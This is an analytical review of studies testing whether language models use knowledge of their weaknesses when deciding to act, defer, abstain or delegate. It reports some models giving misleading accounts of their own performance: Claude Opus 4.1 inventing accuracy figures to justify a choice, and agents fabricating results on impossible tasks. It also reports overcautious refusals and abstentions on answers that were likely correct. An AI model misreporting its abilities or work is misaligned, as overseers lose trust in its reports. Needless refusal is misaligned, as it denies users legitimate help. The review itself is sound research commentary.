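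If Wang scored each task separately in this way, as the formula suggests, only scores above 0.5 prove miscalibration. Wang lists confidence intervals for twelve models, and only those for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x22B lie entirely above 0.5. The other models may also be poor at predicting mixed tasks, but their scores don't establish it.

Feedback on their results hardly changed the models' bets. After being told how they had done in one domain, most models bet about the same on related questions as on unrelated ones. An evaluator's tone had more influence. For nine of twelve models, positive or negative remarks shifted the scores more than neutral changes in difficulty did.

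### The agent tasks and their four conditions

The agent test has 597 tasks, each made of two parts from different domains. For each part, the model can go ahead alone, use a tool or defer. The main analysis uses the 297 tasks that are the same for every model. Wang tailored the other 300 to individual models by pairing a strong domain with a weak one.

The tasks come in three formats. In one, the model uses tools whenever it chooses. In another, it stops at checkpoints to decide how to proceed. In the third, it has no tools, and Wang looks only at features of the answer, such as hedging.

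The main measure is the confident failure rate (CFR), the share of all weak-domain parts on which the model went ahead alone and was wrong. The models usually did perform poorly in their weak domains, even though MIRROR defines these relative to each model's own median. Their average accuracy on plain answers in these domains ranged from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Wang compared four conditions.

| Condition | What changes | Mean CFR | Standard deviation across models |
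|---|---|---|---|
| No information | The model gets only the task | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| Scores shown | The model also sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 | 0.181 |
| Scores plus instruction | The model is also told how it should act on them | 0.514 | 0.215 |
| External routing | A rule outside the model sends weak-domain parts elsewhere | 0.143 | 0.239 |

Showing the scores made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Adding the instruction lowered the rate by nine percentage points, and routing lowered it by another 37. Wang argues that if models failed because they didn't know their weak domains, showing them the scores should have helped. Since it didn't, and taking the decision away from the models worked well, Wang concludes that the problem is how models use what they know. Wang recommends measuring a model's abilities from outside and enforcing the results with routing, rather than trying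 to improve its self-knowledge.

### Attempting less or choosing better

CFR equals the chance that the model goes ahead on a weak-domain part, multiplied by the chance that it is then wrong. A high rate can therefore come from going ahead too readily, from low ability, or from both.

If a model always goes ahead, its CFR is its error rate in its weak domains. A model that gets 80 percent of its weakest subject right therefore scores 0.20. A weaker model with 35 percent accuracy scores 0.65 if it always goes ahead, and 0.325 if it tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for help. The stronger model gets the best score even though it never considers its limits.

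In Wang's format without tools, where the models did every part themselves, they failed on 70 percent of weak-domain parts. This is a rough estimate of the CFR for models that always go ahead, and the overall mean CFR of 0.600 is not far below it. A model with the same error rate would reach 0.600 by going ahead on a random 86 percent of weak-domain parts. Much of the mean CFR therefore reflects how hard the questions were. Consistent with this, Wang found that accuracy was the best predictor of CFR (r = −0.386).

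For eleven models, Wang also reports separately how many parts each did alone and how many of those it got right, though these figures combine strong and weak domains.

| Condition | Done alone | Done alone and wrong | Error rate on parts done alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 89.8% | 57.4% | 63.9% |
| Scores shown | 84.7% | 53.7% | 63.4% |
| Scores plus instruction | 76.5% | 47.7% | 62.4% |
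| External routing | 45.7% | 24.7% | 54.0% |

When the models were given scores and an instruction, the share of all parts that they attempted alone and failed was 9.7 percentage points lower than when they had no information. Attempting fewer parts alone would have lowered this share by 8.5 points even if their error rate had stayed the same. Only about 1.2 points came from choosing better which parts to attempt, so the instruction mostly made the models more cautious in general.

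The same calculation for routing gives a total fall of 32.7 points, of which 28.2 came from the models attempting about half as much work. Routing did pick out the harder work to some extent, since the error rate on what remained fell from 64 to 54 percent. Whether routing is worthwhile depends on who does the work taken away from the models and at what cost.

Routing is bound to lower CFR, because CFR counts only the weak-domain parts that the model does alone, and the routing rule takes weak-domain parts away from the model. A rule that removed all of them would reduce CFR to zero for any model, regardless of its self-knowledge. The observed CFR was 0.143 because the models still did some weak-domain parts alone. The fall from 0.514 to 0.143 therefore does not show whether the models' monitoring or their control was at fault, since the models no longer made the choice.

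The reported 76 percent reduction also seems too large. Wang puts the reduction at about 60 percent in each of the two formats that had external routing. The format without tools had a high failure rate but no routing condition. Its results probably inflated the 76 percent figure by raising the average for the no-information condition without entering the average for routing. A separate analysis using three definitions of a weak domain, including one with a fixed cut-off of 40 percent accuracy, gives reductions of 53 to 61 percent.

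Some of the individual rates are hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 has a CFR of 1.000. Wang attributes this to the model going ahead on every part, but a rate of 1.000 also requires every one of its weak-domain answers to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test, has a rate of 0.937. An author checked 50 agent-task results and agreed with the automatic scoring on 98 percent of them, so a general scoring fault is unlikely. But a check that small could easily miss a fault affecting only one or two models.

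The tasks may contain errors. Wang had not finished checking the answer key with other models before submitting the paper, and one such check flagged 54 of the 297 shared tasks for review. If the key is wrong, some correct answers would be counted as confident failures.

### The MIRROR gap and the Knowing-Doing Index

Wang's main evidence about self-knowledge is the MIRROR gap. This is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and its accuracy when it answers plainly, averaged over the domains. The gap averages 0.170, which Wang takes as a sign of systematic overconfidence.

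The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy in the betting format and its accuracy in the other format. It doesn't measure overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on how much the model bets. A model that bet 10 points on every wrong answer would have a gap of zero if it was equally accurate in both formats, and a model that bet ideally would have a large gap if the betting format made it much more accurate.

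The betting format does seem to improve the models' answers. Wang gave three models a version of the betting prompt that asked for a confidence rating instead of a stake. Their mean accuracy was 56.6 percent on plain answers, 60.6 percent with the rating and 70.7 percent with the bet. Wang suggests that the incentive changes how the models behave. The gap therefore mostly reflects better answers when points were at stake, and a domain that looks weak on plain answers might look stronger with another prompt.

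The Knowing-Doing Index builds on the gap. Its formula is

index = gap − (1 − CFR).

Wang takes a negative value to mean that the model knows better than it acts, and reports negative values for 13 of the 16 models. But the index goes down when a model fails less. With the average gap of 0.170, an agent that never failed would score −0.83, and one that always failed would score +0.17. Any model with that gap scores below zero unless its CFR is above 0.83, so most models would probably have negative scores. The index also counts a larger gap as more self-knowledge, although Wang elsewhere treats it as more overconfidence.

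Several of the index's printed values don't follow from its formula. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.139 and CFR of 0.387 give 0.139 − 0.613 = −0.474, but the printed value is −0.028. Llama 3.3 70B's gap of 0.267 and CFR of 0.547 give −0.186, but the printed value is +0.049. The index is best disregarded. Wang calls it a supplementary diagnostic and doesn't base the main argument on it.

Wang also planned in advance to test whether the gap predicts CFR. It did not after controlling for accuracy (partial r = −0.044, p = 0.557). Wang takes this as evidence that self-knowledge and action are disconnected. But a measure that doesn't capture self-knowledge would give the same null result, so the finding doesn't settle whether they are.

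### Missing data, temperature and the human pilot

Failed calls to the models left 28 percent of the agent-task parts without data. Wang's checks suggest that these data were not missing at random, and the paper reports how much routing reduces CFR under different assumptions about the missing answers. If they are all counted as wrong, routing reduces CFR from 0.706 to 0.349. Under a looser assumption, the reduction could be anywhere from 12 to 78 percent. The paper gives no such bounds for the comparison between showing scores and not showing them, although that comparison matters more to Wang's argument.

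The main runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model almost always gives its most likely answer. Wang repeated 100 of the agent tasks on five models at a temperature of 0.7. Routing still reduced CFR, by 44 to 96 percent. But with no information, the five models' average CFR was 0.38, down from 0.71 in the main runs, and Mistral Large's was 0.260, down from 0.907.

Wang suggests that the rate fell because random sampling sometimes produces a right answer where the most likely answer is wrong. But it must also sometimes do the reverse, so this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The smaller set of tasks may have contributed. Changing the sampling setting and the set of tasks lowered Mistral Large's rate by more than routing lowered the average rate in the main experiment, so a model's absolute CFR shouldn't be treated as stable.

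Twenty people took a pilot version of the test, and their average CFR was 0.000, compared with 0.387 for the best model. The participants scored close to the maximum on the basic questions, so they had few failures to avoid. Because the usual rule for finding weak domains failed, Wang used each person's two lowest-scoring domains. Someone who answers nearly everything correctly gets a CFR near zero even if they never ask for help, so the pilot is weak evidence that people know when to do so.

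In a larger comparison, Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, gave the same seven tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people for its MetaLoop benchmark. The tasks test how well they judge their own uncertainty, act on that judgement and learn from feedback. Models' accuracy did not predict how well they did these things, which is another reason not to infer self-control from CFR, since it depends heavily on accuracy.

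### Why showing the scores changed so little

MIRROR's most useful result is that models behaved much the same when shown their domain scores. This result doesn't depend on the MIRROR gap, the index or the effect of routing. It is also direct evidence against the view that models fail confidently only because they lack information about their abilities.

Despite the null result, a small effect is quite possible, though nothing close to the one that good self-knowledge should have if models acted on it fully. Wang's effect size implies that the change in CFR varied between models by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so sixteen models are too few to rule out a true average reduction of five to eight points. In the eleven-model figures for all domains, the share of parts that models did alone fell by five points when they saw their scores.

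Even a completely null result would have more than one possible explanation. A model might read the score but not use it, as Wang believes. It might also use the score with a poor threshold for acting, since the score doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do.

The model might also trust its confidence in a particular answer more than its record in the subject. Suppose it sees that it gets 35 percent of social questions right but is 95 percent confident of its answer to this one. Going ahead could then be consistent with its own estimate, and the mistake would be the 95 percent. That would be a failure of monitoring on the single question rather than the domain. Wang's design can't show whether this happens because it doesn't record the model's confidence in each part when it chooses. Barkan and colleagues did record confidence in each task, and found that choices roughly followed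 the models' stated confidence.

Other experiments show that models do respond when the information concerns the case they are deciding. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film preferences. With each case, the model read how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases. It made a prediction, then chose in a separate step whether to act on it or escalate to a human. All eight models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher.

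That design differs from MIRROR's in several ways that might matter. The figure applied to a narrow group of similar cases, and the model had already committed to a prediction and only had to decide whether to escalate. The figure also described the rule rather than the model's own record, so the experiment doesn't show that models would use their own scores equally well.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and the results varied widely. The estimate was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100 percent, which means the model tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Yet in MIRROR the same model went ahead and failed on 55 percent of its weak-domain parts. How readily a model acts alone thus seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented, and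 a single benchmark can't establish that a model generally acts rashly.

Confidence expressed in words can also change a model's choice. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine open-weight models reason about a question, then added one sentence to the end of the reasoning saying that the model either felt confident in its answer or did not. The model could continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in behaviour came from that sentence.

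Doubt led to more tool use in all 18 combinations of model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models tested separately, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points. These effects are much larger than the effect of the scores in MIRROR. A statement about the current answer, in the model's own voice and placed just before the choice, may influence the model more than a list of scores by subject.

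The extra tool use was mostly on the wrong questions. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed alone, or switched to answering alone on one it had got right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42 percent, only two points higher than if the same changes had been made on random questions. A few models did better. Qwen3 4B beat the random baseline by 19 points on one task but only one point on the other.

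Wang's instruction had a similar effect, making models attempt less without making them much better at choosing what to attempt. The inserted sentences didn't identify which questions were hard, so to choose well the models also had to use their own knowledge of that. They had a little of this knowledge, since without any added sentence they used the tool more often on questions they would fail, but the median difference was only 5.6 points.

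Saxena and Upadhyay also let the models consult an expert without penalty and told them it would return a correct answer. Asking every time would therefore maximize accuracy, but the models still answered by themselves on 19 to 96 percent of questions, depending mainly on the task. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, since even a model that is 99 percent confident should expect to do better by asking. The models may have favored independence or brevity for its own sake, or they may not have compared the options at all.

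In one experiment in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models had to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, taking into account how accurate each had been earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 kept fairly good track of the teammate's accuracy. But it sometimes invented a figure for its own accuracy, apparently to suit the choice it was about to make, and sometimes chose the opposite of what its reasoning supported. It is unclear whether the invented figure caused the choice or justified it afterwards. If models treat their own scores this way, giving them correct scores in the prompt may have little influence on their choices.

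### Later tests that separate knowing from acting

No one appears to have published a rerun of MIRROR on models from late 2026. Two later benchmarks test something similar on newer models, but neither defines weakness by a model's own accuracy in a domain.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use tools only when they need them. Its 1,076 tasks include some that require a tool, such as finding live data, some that a model can do by itself, such as translation, and some that mix the two. In one test, the model named the tools it would need without using any. In another, it did the task and could use tools freely. The scores measure how closely the tools the model named or used match the ones the task requires, with 100 as a perfect match.

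| Model | Tool required: naming / using | Mixed: naming / using | No tool required: naming / using |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 / 93.9 | 85.5 / 50.1 | 68.1 / 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6 / 81.5 | 86.0 / 36.6 | 94.2 / 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 / 86.2 | 74.1 / 57.3 | 36.7 / 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.3 / 93.8 | 57.5 / 46.8 | 33.2 / 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.0 / 84.6 | 55.0 / 37.1 | 27.4 / 52.4 |

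For tasks that required no tool, the score is the share on which the model named or used none. GPT-5.5 judged that it needed no tool on 68 percent of these tasks but went without one on only 33 percent. This is clearer evidence than MIRROR's that judgement and action differ, because Li and colleagues measured both on the same tasks and in the same way.

However, most of the models that acted against their stated judgement on these tasks asked for help they had said they didn't need. This is the opposite of the mistake Wang describes in MIRROR, where models don't ask for help they do need. When no tool was required, GPT-4.1's actions were better than its judgements, the reverse of GPT-5.5. A general failure of control would not explain both patterns. The prompts may be part of the reason, since a model asked to list the tools it needs may list some because it was asked to, and a model given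 tools may use them because they are available.

Calling an unnecessary tool is also a mild mistake, because it wastes time and money but the answer may still be right. Qwen3-Max completed 96 percent of the tasks that needed no tool, even though it called one on 81 percent of them.

It is more serious when an agent recognises a problem and then acts as if it weren't there. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which cites MIRROR, tests for this by altering computer tasks so that an agent cannot properly complete them, for example by asking it to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An agent should notice the obstacle, report it and stop. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but met all the requirements for a correct response in only 26.

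The difference of 44 percentage points overstates how often the agent knowingly carried on. To pass, the agent also had to avoid making up a result, stop in the prescribed way and give the correct reason, so an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason would fail. In a separate initial run on the same tasks, the difference was 22 points. Chen and colleagues warn that the difference doesn't measure how recognising an obstacle affects what the agent does next.

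These tasks also have an obvious correct response, whatever the agent's abilities, because nobody can complete them. In MIRROR, the right choice on a task in a weak domain is less clear, because the agent might succeed.

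## Choices with a price on failure

Most of the tests described so far left the agent to guess how much a mistake mattered. When experimenters state the payoffs, they can use the threshold formula to calculate the minimum confidence at which going ahead is worthwhile, then check a model's choices against it. Barkan and colleagues did this and concluded that models choose sensibly but overestimate their chances of success. Most experiments that vary the payoffs find instead that models hardly change their choices when the penalty for mistakes increases.

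### Predictions made before trying

Barkan and colleagues first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their own success on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that require writing a Python function. For each task, the model could reply only with a percentage, its chance of solving the task in one attempt. The prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction of success could later lead to "a very costly mistake". Separately, each model attempted every task.

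Every model was overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. A more capable model is not reliably a better judge of what it can do. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and discrimination improved as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

### The contract game

The contracts mentioned earlier, which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, used the same tasks. A model received nine offers in a row and stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each one. If it accepted, it learned immediately after its attempt whether its code had passed every test. All earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation.

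The offers came from two pools: 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine offers, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and every model played all 512. Half of the offers at each position were therefore solvable, regardless of the earlier offers. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the pools were made, so Barkan and colleagues replaced the tasks whose pool didn't match those two models' results.

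If a model accepts a share *h* of the solvable contracts and a share *f* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is (*h* − *f*)/2 dollars. Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average. Accepting only the solvable ones earns 50 cents per offer.

GPT 4.1's predictions and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine offers, despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts, which is the right number, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve, and its average predicted success fell only a little.

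A model can earn more in this way without learning anything about which tasks it can do. Suppose it is offered 100 contracts it can solve and 100 it can't. It estimates a 95 percent chance of success on 80 of the solvable contracts and 50 of the unsolvable ones, and 85 percent on the rest. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the contracts at 95 percent, it wins $80 and loses $50, a profit of 15 cents per offer. Its estimates are the same in both cases, so the AUROC is 0.65 in both. No other cut-off on these estimates would earn more, so the model could increase its profit further only by discriminating better between solvable and unsolvable contracts.

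The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer, again mainly by accepting fewer offers. Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model's average prediction fell to the true rate of 50 percent.

### Deriving a utility function from the choices

To decide whether these choices were rational, Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model acted as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which describes how much the model values each level of wealth. Wealth here is the profit so far, which ranges from −$8 to +$8 when an offer arrives.

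They grouped the offers by wealth, then looked within each group for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of the threshold.

They then used the fact that a rational agent whose confidence is exactly at its threshold doesn't care whether it accepts. If *p* is the threshold at wealth *w*, and *u* is utility, then

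*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the utility of every other level of wealth, one dollar at a time. For every model, utility rose with wealth, as it should for an agent that prefers more money. It also rose by less with each extra dollar, which economists call risk aversion. The paper concludes from these patterns that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated odds.

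### What the rationality test leaves open

Half of that test could hardly have failed. Rearranging the equation gives

[*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] / [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)] = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The right-hand side is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the derived utility always rises with wealth. Even a model that picked a threshold at random for each level of wealth would pass.

Risk aversion here means a threshold above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, each dollar would be worth only a quarter of the one before, and unlimited winnings would be worth just a third more than the first dollar. It is hard to believe that a model values money like this. A risk-averse agent also gives up some average profit for safety, but Sonnet 3.5 raised its average profit by becoming more cautious. A more likely explanation is that it learned from its failures to act on lower odds of success than the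 ones it kept stating.

The remaining evidence is how well a threshold fits the decisions. Barkan and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they were meant to explain, with a separate threshold for each level of wealth. If a model accepts 95 percent of offers, a threshold of zero, which accepts every offer, fits 95 percent of its decisions, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model uses its confidence. The fit is more convincing for Sonnet 3.5, which accepted only about half of the later offers.

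Even a perfect fit might come from the format of the reply. The model wrote its chance of success just before its decision, on the same line, and Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment showed that a sentence about confidence placed just before a choice can change the choice. The model was also instructed to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed" and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. An agent at work usually has no such instructions and doesn't have to write down its odds first.

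A model's stated confidence may reflect its decision as well as influence it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The pattern held in four models without reasoning and four with it. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of how ready the model is to commit. If that is right, we should expect stated confidence and decisions to agree closely, and their agreement doesn't show that the model weighed its chance of success against the payoffs.

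Other features of the game also limit what we can conclude from it. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting the result. They also left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. On the remaining tasks, a model could predict its own results just as well by knowing what is hard for language models in general. Most important, every contract had the same payoffs, so the game can't show whether a model would be more careful if failure cost $10.

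### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers in a test called RiskEval. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. To maximise its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being correct is above about 0.09 at the lowest penalty, 0.91 at a penalty of 10 and 0.99 at a penalty of 100. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and stated their confidence.

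Neither the stated confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much with the penalty. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so that results from different penalties can be averaged. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices that fit the model's own confidence | Score from its own choices | Score if the threshold is applied to its confidence |
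|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The clearest case is GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond. At these penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent confident. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 68 percent, and only 0.5 percent of its choices were consistent with its own confidence estimates. Inflated estimates can't explain this, because the estimates were too low to justify answering.

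All ten models would have lost points on Humanity's Last Exam even if they had followed their own confidence estimates perfectly, because they were too sure of too many wrong answers. At high penalties, the ten averaged −0.73 with their own choices and −0.19 with the threshold applied for them, so failure to use the estimates accounts for about three quarters of the loss and overconfidence for the rest. Averaged over all penalties, the figures are −0.34 and −0.15, a split closer to even. Overconfidence accounts for a smaller share at high penalties because even inflated confidence rarely reaches a threshold of 0.99, whereas it often exceeds 0.5.

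Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same insensitivity to penalties in 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they should maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time while getting more than 10 percent of answers wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that answers everything and gets one question in ten wrong averages 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6 points per question. Abstention and error rates alone don't show why the models rarely abstained, because a model that was certain of every answer would behave the same way.

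Some models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. Models can also be too cautious. Moon notes that in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10 percent.

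### When the probability is supplied

A cleaner test of control supplies the estimate instead of relying on the model's own. Moon showed models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, a model that followed the threshold exactly would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. Twelve small open models averaged 0.037.

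The small models did better, scoring 0.182, when Moon posed the same choice without a question or answer. This resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle a bare gamble much better than a question with the same payoffs. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by less than four percentage points. Some of the small models' choices depended about as much on their own opinion of the answer as on the probability they were told, so the test did not fully remove the effect of their own estimates.

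If models can do each step separately, splitting the task up should help. Wu and colleagues tested this with three separate requests, asking the model to answer the question, state its confidence, and then choose whether to submit the answer under the given payoffs. On graduate-level science questions worth +1 or −8, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in one prompt made almost no difference. Reasoning models also improved, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from −1.41 to −0.23.

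With separate requests, the models were far more likely to calculate an expected value before choosing. Those that skipped the calculation were sometimes too cautious. One declined to submit an answer it was 95 percent sure of, giving the severity of an 8-point loss as its reason, although submitting had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points.

GPT-4o's results under this method show both faults in one model. It averaged −0.05 with an 8-point penalty for wrong answers, but −1.12 with a 4-point penalty. It must have refused many more questions at the higher penalty, so it was now responding to the penalty's size. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.89 at the higher penalty and 0.80 at the lower, and the model's confidence in many wrong answers probably fell between the two. Once it applied the rule, overconfidence was the main obstacle to a better score.

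When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the three-step method slightly lowered the average score, because models still declined questions where even a random guess would have had a positive expected score.

### Why the contract game gave a different answer

Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices followed their stated confidence, while RiskEval found that they mostly did not. Much of this conflict arises because the studies tested different things. A model can be more willing to act when it is more confident, as in the contract game, and still require nearly the same confidence before acting, however large the penalty for failure. The contract game would not detect that fault because its stakes never changed.

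The cut-offs suggest that the models did not base them on the payoffs. In the contract game, where failure carried a small penalty, every model's fitted threshold for its stated odds was stricter than the 0.5 given by the formula. The models were far too lenient under RiskEval's high penalties, answering with an average confidence of 0.5 to 0.7 when the threshold should have been at least 0.91.

The wording of the instructions is one possible reason. Barkan and colleagues urged caution, whereas RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer". But Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if their confidence was too low, and almost nothing changed.

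The order of events is a more plausible explanation. In the contract game, the model stated its odds and chose before doing any work. In RiskEval, it had to give an answer, a confidence and a decision in one reply, in which the answer came first. A model that has written an answer has in effect decided to submit it. Wu and colleagues' gains from separating the steps also support this explanation. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that the order was the cause. Running the contract game with several penalties, and asking for the odds in a separate conversation, would help test whether it was.

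### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

An experimenter can also raise the threshold for answering by rewarding the model for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Their prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. Of the parts they varied, the reward for abstaining most affected whether models answered.

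The formula predicts part of that. Starting from payoffs of +1, −1 and 0, each point added to the reward for abstaining raises the threshold by 0.5, while a small increase in the penalty raises it half as much per point. A rational agent would therefore also respond more to a small increase in the reward than to an equal increase in the penalty.

In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was the better choice only when the chance of being right was above 70 percent. GPT-5 mini had answered 97 percent of a set of obscure factual questions when simply asked. Under these payoffs it answered 56 percent, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53 to 36 percent. This was an improvement, but a model that estimated its chances accurately and followed the threshold would be right on at least 70 percent of the questions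 it answered, and GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5 percent. It averaged about 0.34 points per question under the announced payoffs, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering.

Inviting models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without any payoffs, had an even larger effect on how often they answered. With this invitation, GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of the questions, and the small Llama-3-8B answered 0.2 percent.

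### Handing a question to a teammate

The choice mentioned earlier, between answering and delegating to a teammate, is the Delegate Game from Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The model first sees the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions, then tries to maximize the pair's total number of correct answers. A correct answer counts the same whoever gives it, so the formula's threshold is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate gets 60 percent right, the model should answer only the questions it has a better than 60 percent chance of getting right.

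Nearly all the models delegated more when their teammate was more accurate, as they should. But some were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered every earlier question correctly. Overconfidence doesn't explain this well, because even a model certain of its own answer would gain nothing by answering in place of a teammate who is never wrong. GPT-5, used without reasoning, was the most reluctant, and the other OpenAI models almost always leaned the same way. Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. Ackerman suggests that these tendencies come from the companies' training.

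The models made some use of their own uncertainty. Ackerman correlated each model's decisions with whether it had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier output probabilities, the correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that correctness alone understates the information the models had. The result was similar but weaker when the models chose before producing any answer.

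Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at answering them. In a simpler version with the same payoffs as the contract game, models gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got nothing for passing. Their choices there depended more on how hard a question would be for an educated person.

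Such choices help only if the team does better than its stronger member would alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. It is also the model that learned to be selective in the contract game. In most other cases the team did much worse than its stronger member, so the model would have done better to always use whichever of the two was more accurate overall than to decide question by question.

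### Keeping an answer, withdrawing it or asking for a hint

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is the source of the keep-or-withdraw test mentioned earlier. It tested 20 models on 524 questions covering six kinds of thinking. On five of the six parts, each model answered, then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. It is zero when a model's choices are unrelated to correctness.

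Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. The difference between the two withdrawal rates was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39 percentage points, and was 28 points for GPT-5.4.

Cacioli describes the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, meaning that the model detects its likely errors but doesn't act on them. The keep-or-withdraw choices alone can't show this, because a model that couldn't tell its wrong answers from its right ones would make the same choices. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was fairly informative in Cacioli's MMLU study, so the model may well have had information about its errors that it didn't use here.

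The ranking of the other models is less certain because some made very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points on the part about executive functions, such as switching between tasks. It answered 97.7 percent of the 88 questions there correctly, so it made only two errors, and it withdrew both. Its average over the other four parts is 26 points, which would put it behind several models that it leads in the published ranking.

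In those five parts, a model lost nothing by keeping an answer, so no threshold applied. In the sixth part, a model chose before answering whether to go ahead for full credit if right and none if wrong, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 went ahead on 98.6 percent of these questions. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they can judge their answers afterwards but don't regulate their choices beforehand.

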